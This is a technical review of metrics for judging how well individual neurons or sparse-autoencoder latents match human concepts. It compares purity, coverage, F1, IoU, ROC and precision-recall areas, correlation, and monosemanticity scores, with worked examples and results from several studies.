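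Even with this meaning, the figure is slightly too high. If all 1,241 Monarchs and 9% of the other 720,295 pictures activated the unit, about 98.1% of the activations would be false alarms, and any lower coverage would reduce that share. For fc6.1199, the share can be at most 98.7%, based on the published counts. The error is small and doesn't change the conclusion about either unit, since there could still be dozens of false alarms for every Monarch.

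### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Purity matters most to someone who wants to know what it means when a unit fires. If a photograph from the AlexNet test set is among the 60 that most strongly activate unit fc6.1199, we can be 98% confident that it shows a Monarch. The unit's low coverage doesn't weaken this inference.

An activation below the same threshold is very weak evidence that a picture does not show a Monarch. The chance that it shows one is 0.172% before looking at the unit, and falls only to 0.164% if the picture is not among the top 60. Anyone who relies on low activation to rule something out, for example to confirm that a text contains nothing dangerous, therefore needs a unit with high coverage.

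The same unit can serve both purposes at different thresholds. If fc6.1199 has an activation of exactly 0, the chance that the image is a Monarch falls to 0.012%, about 14 times lower than before the activation was known. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarchs (6%) also have an activation of 0 and would be missed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a miss would be.

Purity also matters more when several units are combined. Suppose three units each have a purity of 1 and a coverage of 0.3, and respond to different pictures of dogs. Reporting a dog whenever any of the three fires gives a purity of 1 and a coverage of 0.9. This rule doesn't help with three units that each have a coverage of 1 and a purity of 0.3, because each unit already responds to every dog, so adding units can only add false alarms.

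Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders for the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They match each human label, such as a bird's striped belly, to a group of up to three latents, and count the group as firing if any latent in it fires. For CLIP, the groups consistently matched labels better than the best single latent did. Choosing latents by a score that gives purity more weight than coverage usually produced the best results. The groups still matched labels much less well than linear probes did.

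Informedness is useful for comparing units across classes of different sizes, or when the share of each class in the test set is arbitrary. If the concept is rare, informedness is a poor guide to whether the concept is present when the unit fires.

Purity is also easier to measure than coverage. Estimating purity requires only inputs that fire the unit, whereas estimating coverage requires inputs that contain the concept, whether or not the unit fires. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), most earlier work obtained such inputs by describing a latent in words, then using the description to write or find texts that should activate it. A poor description could therefore make a good latent seem to miss many cases. The paper proposes a way to measure coverage, which it calls sensitivity, without a description.

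### The same disagreement in later studies

Later work also found that different measures give different results for the same units. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One measure counted units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other pictures, and it classed up to 20% of units in a layer as face-selective. The other three (two statistical tests and a measure that accounts for the spread of responses) classed at most 3% as selective. When Lado and Dobs scored whole convolutional channels instead of single positions, the measure based on spread gave the highest share, up to 35%.

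Newer models show a similar gap between purity and coverage. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept directions in models including Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which handles text and images (an image token represents a small patch of the picture). For each direction, they compared tokens that belonged to the concept with tokens from inputs that did not contain it. At the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens had activations above the 98th percentile of the other tokens, so a threshold set there gives a coverage of about 0.4 and a false alarm rate of 2%.

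For whole pictures, the results can be much better, because one strong token is enough to detect a concept. Goldberg and colleagues found that most pictures containing a concept had at least one token above the 98th percentile. But false alarms add up too. If each picture had 100 tokens, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 87% of pictures without the concept would have at least one false alarm.

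A higher threshold avoids this. Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens exceeded the threshold, so a threshold can miss at least 90% of a concept's tokens and still work well for detecting the concept in pictures. On the COCO collection of photographs, detection based on the strongest token reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens. For sparse autoencoder latents, however, detection was about equally good over a range of thresholds.

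Proteins offer a cleaner test because the type of amino acid at each position is known exactly. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined 743 latents from one layer of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, and classed 98 of them as pure. Eighteen amino acids had more than one pure latent, and these latents differed in coverage.

Latents with higher coverage tended to score higher on a separate measure of stability, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The pure latent with the highest coverage was stable for all 18 amino acids, compared with 10 expected by chance. Of the other 78 pure latents, only 29 were stable. A researcher who measured only purity would have had no reason to prefer one of these latents to another.

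## Scores that combine purity and coverage

Purity and coverage can rank two units differently. For example, one unit might have a purity of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.3, while another has a purity of 0.3 and a coverage of 0.9. Researchers who compare thousands of units, or thousands of possible names for one unit, therefore often use a single score that falls as false alarms or misses increase.

### F1 and intersection over union

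F1 is the harmonic mean of purity and coverage. Network Dissection applies intersection over union (IoU) to pixels, but it works for any kind of input. In terms of the two-by-two table:

F1 = 2 × purity × coverage / (purity + coverage) = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

IoU = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Turning the IoU upside down shows how it depends on purity and coverage. Since (*a* + *b* + *c*)/*a* = (*a* + *b*)/*a* + (*a* + *c*)/*a* − 1,

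1/IoU = 1/purity + 1/coverage − 1

The lower of purity and coverage has the greater effect on intersection over union (IoU). A unit with a purity of 1 and a coverage of 0.05 has an IoU of 0.05, while the ordinary average of purity and coverage is 0.525.

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it rises whenever IoU rises, and the two scores always rank units in the same order, as Oikarinen and colleagues prove. For their six-picture unit, "pet" scores 1 on both, "dog" has an F1 of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.67, and "animal" has an F1 of 0.67 and an IoU of 0.50. Averages of the two scores can rank layers differently. If one layer has two units with IoUs of 1 and 0, and another has two units with IoUs of 0.45, the first layer has the higher average IoU (0.50 against 0.45) but the lower average F1 (0.50 against 0.62).

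### What a cut-off of 0.04 permits

At Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04, 1/purity and 1/coverage add up to 26, so if purity and coverage are equal, each is 1/13, or about 0.077. For example, a channel would have an IoU of 0.04 for dogs if it fired on 1,300 pixels, only 100 of them dog pixels, in a collection with 1,300 dog pixels. More than 90% of the pixels it fired on would show something other than a dog, and it would miss more than 90% of the dog pixels.

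| IoU | Purity and coverage, if equal | Coverage, if purity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.077 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Freiesleben calls the cut-off surprisingly low and objects that it came without further explanation. *Network Dissection* (2017) says that its qualitative results are insensitive to the cut-off, although the number of detectors depends on it. That is a reasonable defence of comparisons between networks, but it doesn't justify calling a particular channel a dog detector.

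Even the best channels fall well short of a perfect match with a concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the method, describes bus and airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25 as good. Gale and colleagues' suggested definition requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A channel needs an IoU above one third to meet this definition, and only an IoU above 0.5 guarantees that it does. But this is a harsh test, because it is applied to pixels rather than whole pictures.

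The firing threshold also limits the scores. Descriptions of the method set it at the top 1% of a channel's activations or, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the top 0.5%. A channel that fires on 0.5% of pixels can't have an IoU above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, and can't reach the 0.04 cut-off for one that covers more than 12.5%. If such a channel fired at random, its average IoU would be at most 0.005 for any concept. The cut-off is at least eight times that, so a channel that passes is probably associated with the concept, though a search through more than a thousand concepts will produce some chance matches.

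### Giving one error more weight

F1 treats purity and coverage as equally important. The more general F-score, which *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes as a weighted harmonic mean of the two, has a setting β for their relative importance:

F_β = (1 + β²) × purity × coverage / (β² × purity + coverage)

In terms of counts, this is (1 + β²)*a* / [(1 + β²)*a* + *b* + β²*c*], so a miss has β² times the weight of a false alarm. That is four times the weight when β = 2 and a quarter of the weight when β = 0.5.

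| Unit | F_0.5 | F1 | F_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity 0.9, coverage 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Purity 0.3, coverage 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that the F-score rests on flawed assumptions that make it unsuitable for most uses. Powers also notes that weighting purity and coverage equally is only the usual practice. A large β favours coverage, which suits units used to rule something out, while a small β favours purity, which suits units whose firing counts as proof. In papers that use "precision" for coverage and "recall" for purity, a large β favours purity instead.

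Whatever the value of β, a single combined score doesn't show whether a unit has low purity or low coverage. A unit that fires on every dog and on an equal number of buses has a purity of 0.5 and a coverage of 1. A unit that fires on half the dogs and nothing else has a purity of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. Both have an IoU of 0.5, although the first responds to two concepts and the second may respond to a narrower one, such as a breed. The counts used to compute IoU also give purity and coverage, so there is little reason not to report them too.

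F1 and IoU also do not correct for chance. A unit that fires on every input has an IoU equal to the concept's prevalence, so it scores 0.8 for a concept found in 80% of inputs. This matters little for rare concepts, but a high score for a common one is weak evidence of specialisation.

### ROC area, AUPRC and correlation

F1 and IoU need a threshold. Two other scores combine the results from every threshold, and a third uses the activations directly.

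The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots coverage against the false alarm rate, *b*/(*b* + *d*), as the threshold falls. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for a unit that responds at random and 1 for a localist unit.

The precision–recall curve plots purity against coverage. The area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average purity at the thresholds where the unit picks up each further example of the concept. A random unit's AUPRC roughly equals the concept's prevalence.

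Pearson correlation measures how closely the activations follow the labels in a straight line. When both are yes-or-no, it equals

(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient between a unit's firing and a concept's presence is 0 on average for a unit that fires at random. If the concept and the firing are both rare, the coefficient is close to √(purity × coverage).

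Suppose a unit responds more strongly to every example of a concept than to 99% of other inputs, but less strongly than to the remaining 1%. The table gives its scores on 100,000 inputs. For the last three rows, the threshold is just low enough for the unit to fire on every example of the concept.

| Score | Concept in 50% of inputs | Concept in 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.99 | 0.99 |
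| AUPRC | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| F1 | 0.995 | 0.17 |
| IoU | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Correlation of firing with label | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The second column has 100 examples of the concept and 999 false alarms. The ROC area divides the false alarms by the 99,900 inputs without the concept, a rate of 1%, so they barely lower it. The other scores compare the false alarms with the hits. Informedness, like the ROC area, divides false alarms by the number of inputs without the concept, which is why the Monarch unit could combine high informedness with very low purity.

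AUPRC is not necessarily the better choice for rare concepts, despite a widespread belief that it is. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that AUPRC is not generally superior for comparing models, and that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which the positive label is more common. The ROC area does not depend on prevalence, which can be an advantage, as it is for informedness.

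Correlation is the only one of these scores that depends on the exact sizes of the activations. For the six-picture unit and "pet", the ROC area, AUPRC and best F1 are all 1. The correlation is 0.92, because the activations vary from 0.6 to 0.9 for pets and from 0 to 0.3 for the other animals. A unit's correlation can therefore be lower because its activations vary within each group, even if they separate the two groups perfectly.

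### Removing half the labels, then doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores detect both kinds of error. They collected 18 scores and evaluation methods, covering 19 earlier studies, and changed the concept labels in two ways.

- In the missing labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it. This imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
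- In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labels by adding the concept to random inputs that lacked it. This imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a dog unit.

Both changes make a correct name worse, so the score should fall. The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if this share was over 90% in both tests, on real units and on ideal ones.

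The real units came from eight settings, including image classifiers trained on ImageNet and Places365, bird-concept detectors and the output units of two GPT-2 language models. The ideal units were simulated to match their concepts exactly, with concept prevalences of about 50%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

The table uses this report's terms and adds the paper's own in quotation marks where they differ. Each cell gives the percentage for real units, then for ideal units.

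| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity ("recall") | 98.7 / 100 | 0 / 0 | Fails |
| Coverage ("precision") | 45.7 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | Passes |
| Accuracy | 23.8 / 60 | 70.4 / 69.7 | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy, firing as the truth | 98.7 / 100 | 53.7 / 60 | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy, label as the truth ("inverse") | 64.2 / 60 | 99.5 / 100 | Fails |
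| ROC area, firing as the truth ("AUC") | 95.0 / 100 | 59.2 / 60 | Fails |
| ROC area, label as the truth ("inverse AUC") | 52.8 / 60 | 100 / 100 | Fails |
| AUPRC, firing as the truth | 95.6 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 | Passes |
| AUPRC, label as the truth ("inverse") | 99.2 / 100 | 95.6 / 89.5 | Borderline |
| Correlation | 99.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | Passes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 / 100 | 60.3 / 43.6 | Fails |
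| Rank correlation | 64.1 / 67.2 | 49.2 / 44.1 | Fails |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.0 / 100 | 59.8 / 19.7 | Fails |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 | Passes |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9 / 100 | 58.8 / 100 | Borderline |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 / 60 | 99.3 / 100 | Fails |

Purity can't fall when labels are added, because the inputs that activate the unit can only gain the concept's label. Coverage stays about the same when labels are removed at random, because the labelled inputs that activate the unit and those that don't shrink in about the same proportion. F1 and IoU fall in both cases. If the number of labels doubles or halves, an ideal unit's F1 drops from 1 to 0.67 and its IoU from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is.

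Most of the other failures occur when concepts are rare. Accuracy is the share of inputs that are hits or correct silences, so a unit that never fires has an accuracy of 99.9% for a concept in 0.1% of inputs. The usual ROC area, with the label as the truth, has a similar weakness. If a concept is equally rare, removing half the labels lowers an ideal unit's area by only 0.0003. Informedness fails too, because balanced accuracy with the label as the truth is informedness rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

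The version of AUPRC that passes, from Oikarinen and colleagues, treats the unit's firing as the ground truth and measures how well the concept label predicts it. The usual version treats the label as the ground truth. Its result is borderline, but its only failure on ideal units was for a concept present in half of the inputs.

Because random labels might imitate real naming mistakes poorly, the researchers repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier using real narrower and broader categories, such as a class and its parent group in a dictionary hierarchy. The same five scores passed.

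F1 and IoU pass less reliably than their averages suggest. When half the labels were removed, they fell for only 57% of the output units of the Places365 network. The firing threshold may be one reason. If a unit fires much more rarely than its concept occurs, its IoU is almost the same as its coverage, which barely changes when labels are missing. A combined score therefore still needs a sensible threshold.

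Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages, passes both, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can change it. When they added 1 to every activation of the bird-concept units, its result on a second test, described below, fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other score stayed the same. The next layer of a network could cancel such a constant, so it shouldn't affect the score.

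### Why top-activating samples hide misses

Labelling every input takes a lot of work, so several studies of language models scored each unit on a sample made up half of the inputs that activated it most strongly and half of random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. On this sample, correlation failed the extra labels test, which it passes on the full data.

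This happens because a small random sample contains almost no examples of a rare concept. If the concept is in 0.1% of inputs, doubling its labels adds another 0.1%. The chance that 25 random inputs include any of the new labels is about 2.5%, and in the simulation the score fell in 2.7% of cases. Since the sample almost never includes the unit's misses, the score in practice measures only purity, which is whether the concept is present in the unit's strongest responses.

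This may explain why Huang and colleagues (2023) found that descriptions of language-model neurons could score very high on such samples yet have fairly low F1 scores. Researchers can still sample the strongest responses more heavily if they correct for it by giving less weight to inputs that were more likely to be chosen.

### Units whose function is known

The second test used units with a known correct name, mostly output units. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They measured this with the AUPRC of the ranking, which is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 if the order is random. The first two columns show results for an ImageNet classifier before and after adding units and names for broader categories.

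| Score being tested | Single classes | With broader categories | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.867 |
| AUPRC, firing as the truth | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.814 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.804 |
| ROC area, label as the truth | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.757 |
| AUPRC, label as the truth | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.690 |
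| Purity | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.672 |

Purity works well when the candidate names are separate classes, but it fails when they include both "animal" and "dog", because both are present whenever a dog unit fires. This is a strong reason not to choose names by purity alone. The evidence for preferring F1 to coverage is much weaker, since they differ by only 0.01 on average.

Correlation probably does best because it needs no threshold. The ranking also depends on the labels. In the three settings where a second model supplied the labels, the version of AUPRC that treats the unit's firing as the truth ranked first. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden units may differ from output units, and in AlexNet the two differed greatly in coverage at perfect purity. The second test is therefore weaker evidence about hidden units than the label tests, which included some hidden units.

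### Later work on sample size and cost

A score that can detect an error in principle may be too noisy to do so in practice. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many inputs each score needs. In their paper, precision means purity and recall means coverage, the reverse of how the earlier paper uses the terms.

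For a concept present in 0.1% of inputs and a unit that fires on 5%, the formulas imply that about 740 inputs are enough to estimate accuracy to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The same precision requires about 15,000 inputs for purity and IoU, and about 740,000 for coverage and the ROC area, because only one input in a thousand contains the concept. In a simulation of such a unit, estimates of coverage and the ROC area also took many more inputs to stabilise than those of purity and IoU.

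Accuracy fails both label tests, so these figures are no reason to prefer it. The 15,000 is also less reassuring than it looks, because the simulated unit's purity and IoU were both only 0.018. An error of 0.05 would be nearly three times that score.

Yan and colleagues also suggest resampling the test set many times and reporting every name that is often the best match, rather than just one. This shows whether a name depends on which inputs were in the test set, but it can't show that the right name was missing from the list of candidates.

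The other obstacle is the cost of labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, ran what they describe as the first study to use paid raters to estimate correlation over all inputs. Having three raters label every picture would have cost about $600 for one unit and one name. Instead, they had two raters label each of 90 pictures, for $0.72. They chose pictures likely to affect the correlation and corrected for the uneven sampling. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, pictures wrongly labelled as showing a rare concept would far outnumber those correctly labelled as showing it, so the researchers also combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was.

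Five automatic methods named 100 hidden units in each of two image classifiers, and the names' average correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. For a yes-or-no unit and a rare concept, a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to purity and coverage of about 0.24 each. Rating errors and graded activations probably lowered these correlations, and better names may exist.

Some of the shortfall comes from allowing only one concept per unit. In an automatic version of the test on one of the classifiers, a vision transformer, the average correlation was 0.30 when each unit was named with its best single concept. Weighted combinations, which used an average of 1.8 concepts per unit, raised it to 0.35.

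## Scores across many concepts and scores without concept labels

F1, IoU and correlation compare a unit with one concept at a time, so they don't show whether a dog unit's false positives are all buses or many different things. Some researchers therefore measure how a unit's response divides among all the concepts on a list. Others use no list and measure how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another.

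### Largest share and entropy

An early score across many concepts comes from *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017). It uses the class labels of the pictures that activate a neuron most, weighted by activation. The paper takes a high score as a sign of a localist code and a low score as a sign of a distributed code.

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, defines two scores that use every input. Let μ_g be a unit's average activation (ignoring its sign) for inputs in group *g*, and let *K* be the number of groups. Each group's share of the response is

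*p*_g = μ_g / (sum of μ over all *K* groups)

and the scores are

largest share = the highest *p*_g

entropy-based score = 1 − (−Σ *p*_g log *p*_g) / log *K*

The sum in the second formula is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. A unit that responds to only one group scores 1 on both measures. A unit that responds equally to every group has a largest share of 1/*K* and an entropy-based score of 0. The monosemanticity score of Abedsoltan and colleagues is a similar share, computed from squared activations.

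Leon calls the largest share "purity", but it generally differs from P(concept | unit fires). If a unit is either on or off, μ_g is its coverage of group *g*, so the largest share equals that probability when all the groups are equally common and none overlap. A unit can score 1 on both with very low coverage, as with the score of Abedsoltan and colleagues.

The two scores can differ when units have the same largest share. Suppose a list has 11 concepts.

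| | Share for "dog" | Share for "bus" | Share for each of nine others | Largest share | Entropy-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Unit 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Leon notes that the largest share contains less information than the entropy-based score, and here it is the same for two very different units. But the more specialised unit doesn't necessarily have the higher entropy-based score. Unit 1 responds equally to dogs and buses, while unit 2 responds ten times as strongly to dogs as to anything else, so unit 2 would be the better dog detector. Reporting the second-largest share as well (0.50 for unit 1 and 0.05 for unit 2) would show this difference.

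Mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, has a different problem in that it can be low even for a perfect detector of one class. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and a unit fires on every picture of one class and on nothing else. Identifying a picture's class takes about 10 bits of information, but this unit provides only 0.011 bits on average, because it doesn't fire on 99.9% of pictures.

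*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out this weakness and proposes Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which compares a unit's activations for one class with its activations overall. The perfect detector would score about 10 bits. However, units that separate a set of classes from the rest also score high. A unit that fired on exactly ten of the 1,000 classes would score 6.6 bits.

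All the scores based on shares depend on the list of concepts. If a researcher removes "bus" from the list above, unit 1 appears to respond only to dogs, and both its scores rise to 1. Adding concepts can also raise the entropy-based score. With only "dog" and "bus" on the list, unit 1 scores 0. Adding nine concepts that don't activate it raises its score to 0.71, and adding 998 instead of nine raises it to 0.90. Scores from studies with different lists are therefore not comparable.

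### Surprisal and selectivity in TabPFN

The search for specialised neurons in TabPFN, the network for tables of data, used a score that also divides a unit's response among concepts. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Ricardo Knauer and Erik Rodner begin with the mutual information between each neuron and each diagnostic code. They then find the share of all neurons that have at least as much information about the code as the neuron in question. If this share is *p*,

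surprisal = −log *p*

selectivity = (surprisal for this code) / (sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes)

With 2,304 neurons, the most informative neuron for a code has a *p* of 1/2,304, which gives it the maximum surprisal, 7.74. Surprisal depends only on rank, so the top neuron gets this maximum even if it carries very little information about the code.

To find out what chance would produce, Knauer and Rodner assume that no neuron has a particular link to any code. In that case *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If there are *C* codes, a neuron's selectivity for one of them averages 1/*C*, and the probability that it reaches *s* or more is

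(1 − *s*)^(*C* − 1)

They multiply this probability by twice the number of neuron–code pairs to correct for testing every pair on two scores. This correction matters because the highest selectivity among 2,304 neurons and 24 codes would be about 0.38 by chance alone.

For each of four prediction tasks, they reported the neuron and the code with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. The ranks in the table are based on the surprisals.

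| Task | Code | Neuron's rank for the code | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death in hospital or transfer to intensive care | Transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

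Half the tasks therefore produced a significant neuron. The most selective of the four was only the fifth most informative about its code, while the least selective ranked first for its code. The tests also assume that the codes are independent and do not account for the effects of scarce data, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge, so the significant results are only suggestive.

Knauer and Rodner note that selectivity tends to be higher when there are fewer concepts, because the denominator has fewer terms. If a neuron has a surprisal of 6 for one code and 1 for every other, its selectivity is 6/10 = 0.60 with five codes but 6/29 ≈ 0.21 with 24. They used codes at three levels of detail, so the same selectivity score represents a very different standard at each level.

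| Number of codes | Example | Average selectivity by chance | Selectivity needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Signs and symptoms | 0.042 | 0.47 |
| 1,239 | Shock | 0.0008 | 0.015 |
| 5,684 | Cardiogenic shock | 0.0002 | 0.0035 |

With the longest list, a neuron could be significantly selective for a code that accounted for less than 1% of its total surprisal. Statistical significance is evidence that the link is not due to chance, but the neuron could still be far from specialised.

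### How many neurons carry a concept

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, compares whole sets of neurons instead of scoring each neuron against a list of concepts. The concepts are constructs in the programming language Python, such as the "for" loop, and the network is OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained to write code. Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs and could reliably compare 169.

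For the "for" loop, one set of prompts contains real loops. Another contains the word "for" in other roles, for example inside a comment. A third, of ordinary code, shows how active each neuron normally is at a similar position. If a neuron's activation is *x*, and its normal average and spread are μ₀ and σ₀, its standardised activation is

*z* = (*x* − μ₀) / σ₀

The neuron's score for the loop is its average *z* on real loops minus its average *z* on the other uses of the word. A score of 2 means that the neuron's average response to real loops is higher by twice its normal spread.

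The neurons with the highest 5% of scores for a construct form its "carrier set". This cutoff gives every construct 7,373 carriers out of the model's 147,456 neurons, so the number of carriers is not a finding. The cutoff also guarantees that constructs share neurons, because with 169 carrier sets of this size, the average neuron belongs to more than eight, however specialised the model is.

The overlap between sets is the informative result, and Wilam compares each overlap with a chance level and a ceiling. The chance level is 0.05, because two random sets of 5% share 5% of their members on average. The ceiling is the share of carriers that stay the same on a second batch of prompts, which has the same basic structures but different names and surrounding code.

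| Carrier sets compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two random sets | 0.05 |
| "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension (a one-line expression that builds a list) | 0.25–0.27 |
| Indented loops and loops that are not indented | 0.49 |
| The same loop, with two batches of prompts | 0.87 |

The two uses of "for" share five times as many carriers as expected by chance, but less than a third as many as the ceiling allows. Most of the carriers therefore respond to something narrower than the word. Indentation also makes a difference, because the indented "for" is a different token.

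Randomly chosen neurons may be too easy a baseline. In an untrained network with random weights, two batches of prompts for the same construct gave an overlap of about 0.28, compared with 0.84 at the first checkpoint saved during training. Some overlap therefore comes from the prompts and the network's architecture. Measuring the overlap between the loop and comprehension neurons in the untrained network is needed to show how much of their sharing comes from training.

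Wilam also shuffled the labels that marked prompts as real uses or other uses for 31 constructs. The real profiles were at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, which is strong evidence that the scores reflect a response to the construct. It is less certain which neurons count as carriers. When Wilam defined normal activity more coarsely, the median overlap between the new and original carrier sets was only 0.73–0.87, depending on the definition.

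### The MonoSemanticity score

All these methods can find only concepts that someone has named in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether the pictures that activate a unit look alike. It uses a second network, DINOv2, to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity *s* of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

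The unit's activations are then rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If *a*ₙ is the rescaled activation for picture *n*, the unit's MonoSemanticity score is a weighted average over all pairs of different pictures:

MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

For example, suppose a unit's activations are 1 and 0.8 for two koala pictures and 0.1 for a picture of a ruler. The koalas have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The koala pair has by far the largest weight, so the score is 0.67, whereas the ordinary average of the three similarities is 0.33. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Units that fire on few pictures could then never score close to 1, as some do, so the published scores almost certainly use the weighted average.)

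Pach and colleagues compared the score with people's judgements. They showed volunteers the 16 pictures that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, barely better than guessing, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by 0.8–0.9. The score therefore matches people's judgements of a unit's strongest responses, at least when the two scores are far apart. The test did not assess coverage, because the volunteers never saw pictures that failed to activate a unit.

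The researchers then compared the original units of the image model CLIP with the latents of sparse autoencoders. The best original unit scored 0.01 in each of the five layers they tested. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many latents as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

Some of this gap may come from the rescaling. Most latents are exactly 0 for most pictures, but the original units are usually active to some degree. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for 100 dog pictures, 0.5 for 9,899 other pictures and 0 for one remaining picture. A threshold of 0.75 separates the dog pictures perfectly from the rest. But pairs without a dog picture carry about 96% of the weight, so if dog pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and all other pairs have 0, the unit's score is 0.0003. Without the picture at 0, the lowest activation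 would be 0.5, rescaling would turn it into 0, and the score would be 0.8. A low score for an original unit is therefore weak evidence that it is unspecialised.

A poor detector can also score highly. A latent that fires only on 20 close-ups of koalas can get a very high score even if the test set contains 1,000 koalas and the latent covers just 2% of them. A unit that fires on every animal and nothing else would score much lower because animals look different from one another. If the pictures showed ten equally common species, with a similarity of 0.8 within a species and 0.2 between species, this perfect animal detector would score about 0.26. Because narrow latents score higher, the measure can rank latents that result from feature splitting or absorption above latents that cover a whole concept.

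### The Tversky score

The MonoSemanticity score also depends on the network that supplies the embeddings. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between two pictures was 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP. A unit that fired at random would score about this average, so a score of 0.5 would be well above chance with DINOv3 and slightly below it with CLIP.

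Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, uses the autoencoder's own latents to compare pictures. A latent counts as active in a picture if its activation is above its average during training. If *B*ₙ is the set of latents active in picture *n*, the similarity of two pictures is

|*B*ₙ ∩ *B*ₘ| / |*B*ₙ ∪ *B*ₘ|

This is the IoU applied to latents instead of pixels. If one picture activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and water, they share three of five latents, for a similarity of 0.6. A latent's score is the average similarity of two pictures that both activate it. The idea is that pictures of the same thing usually have other things in common too.

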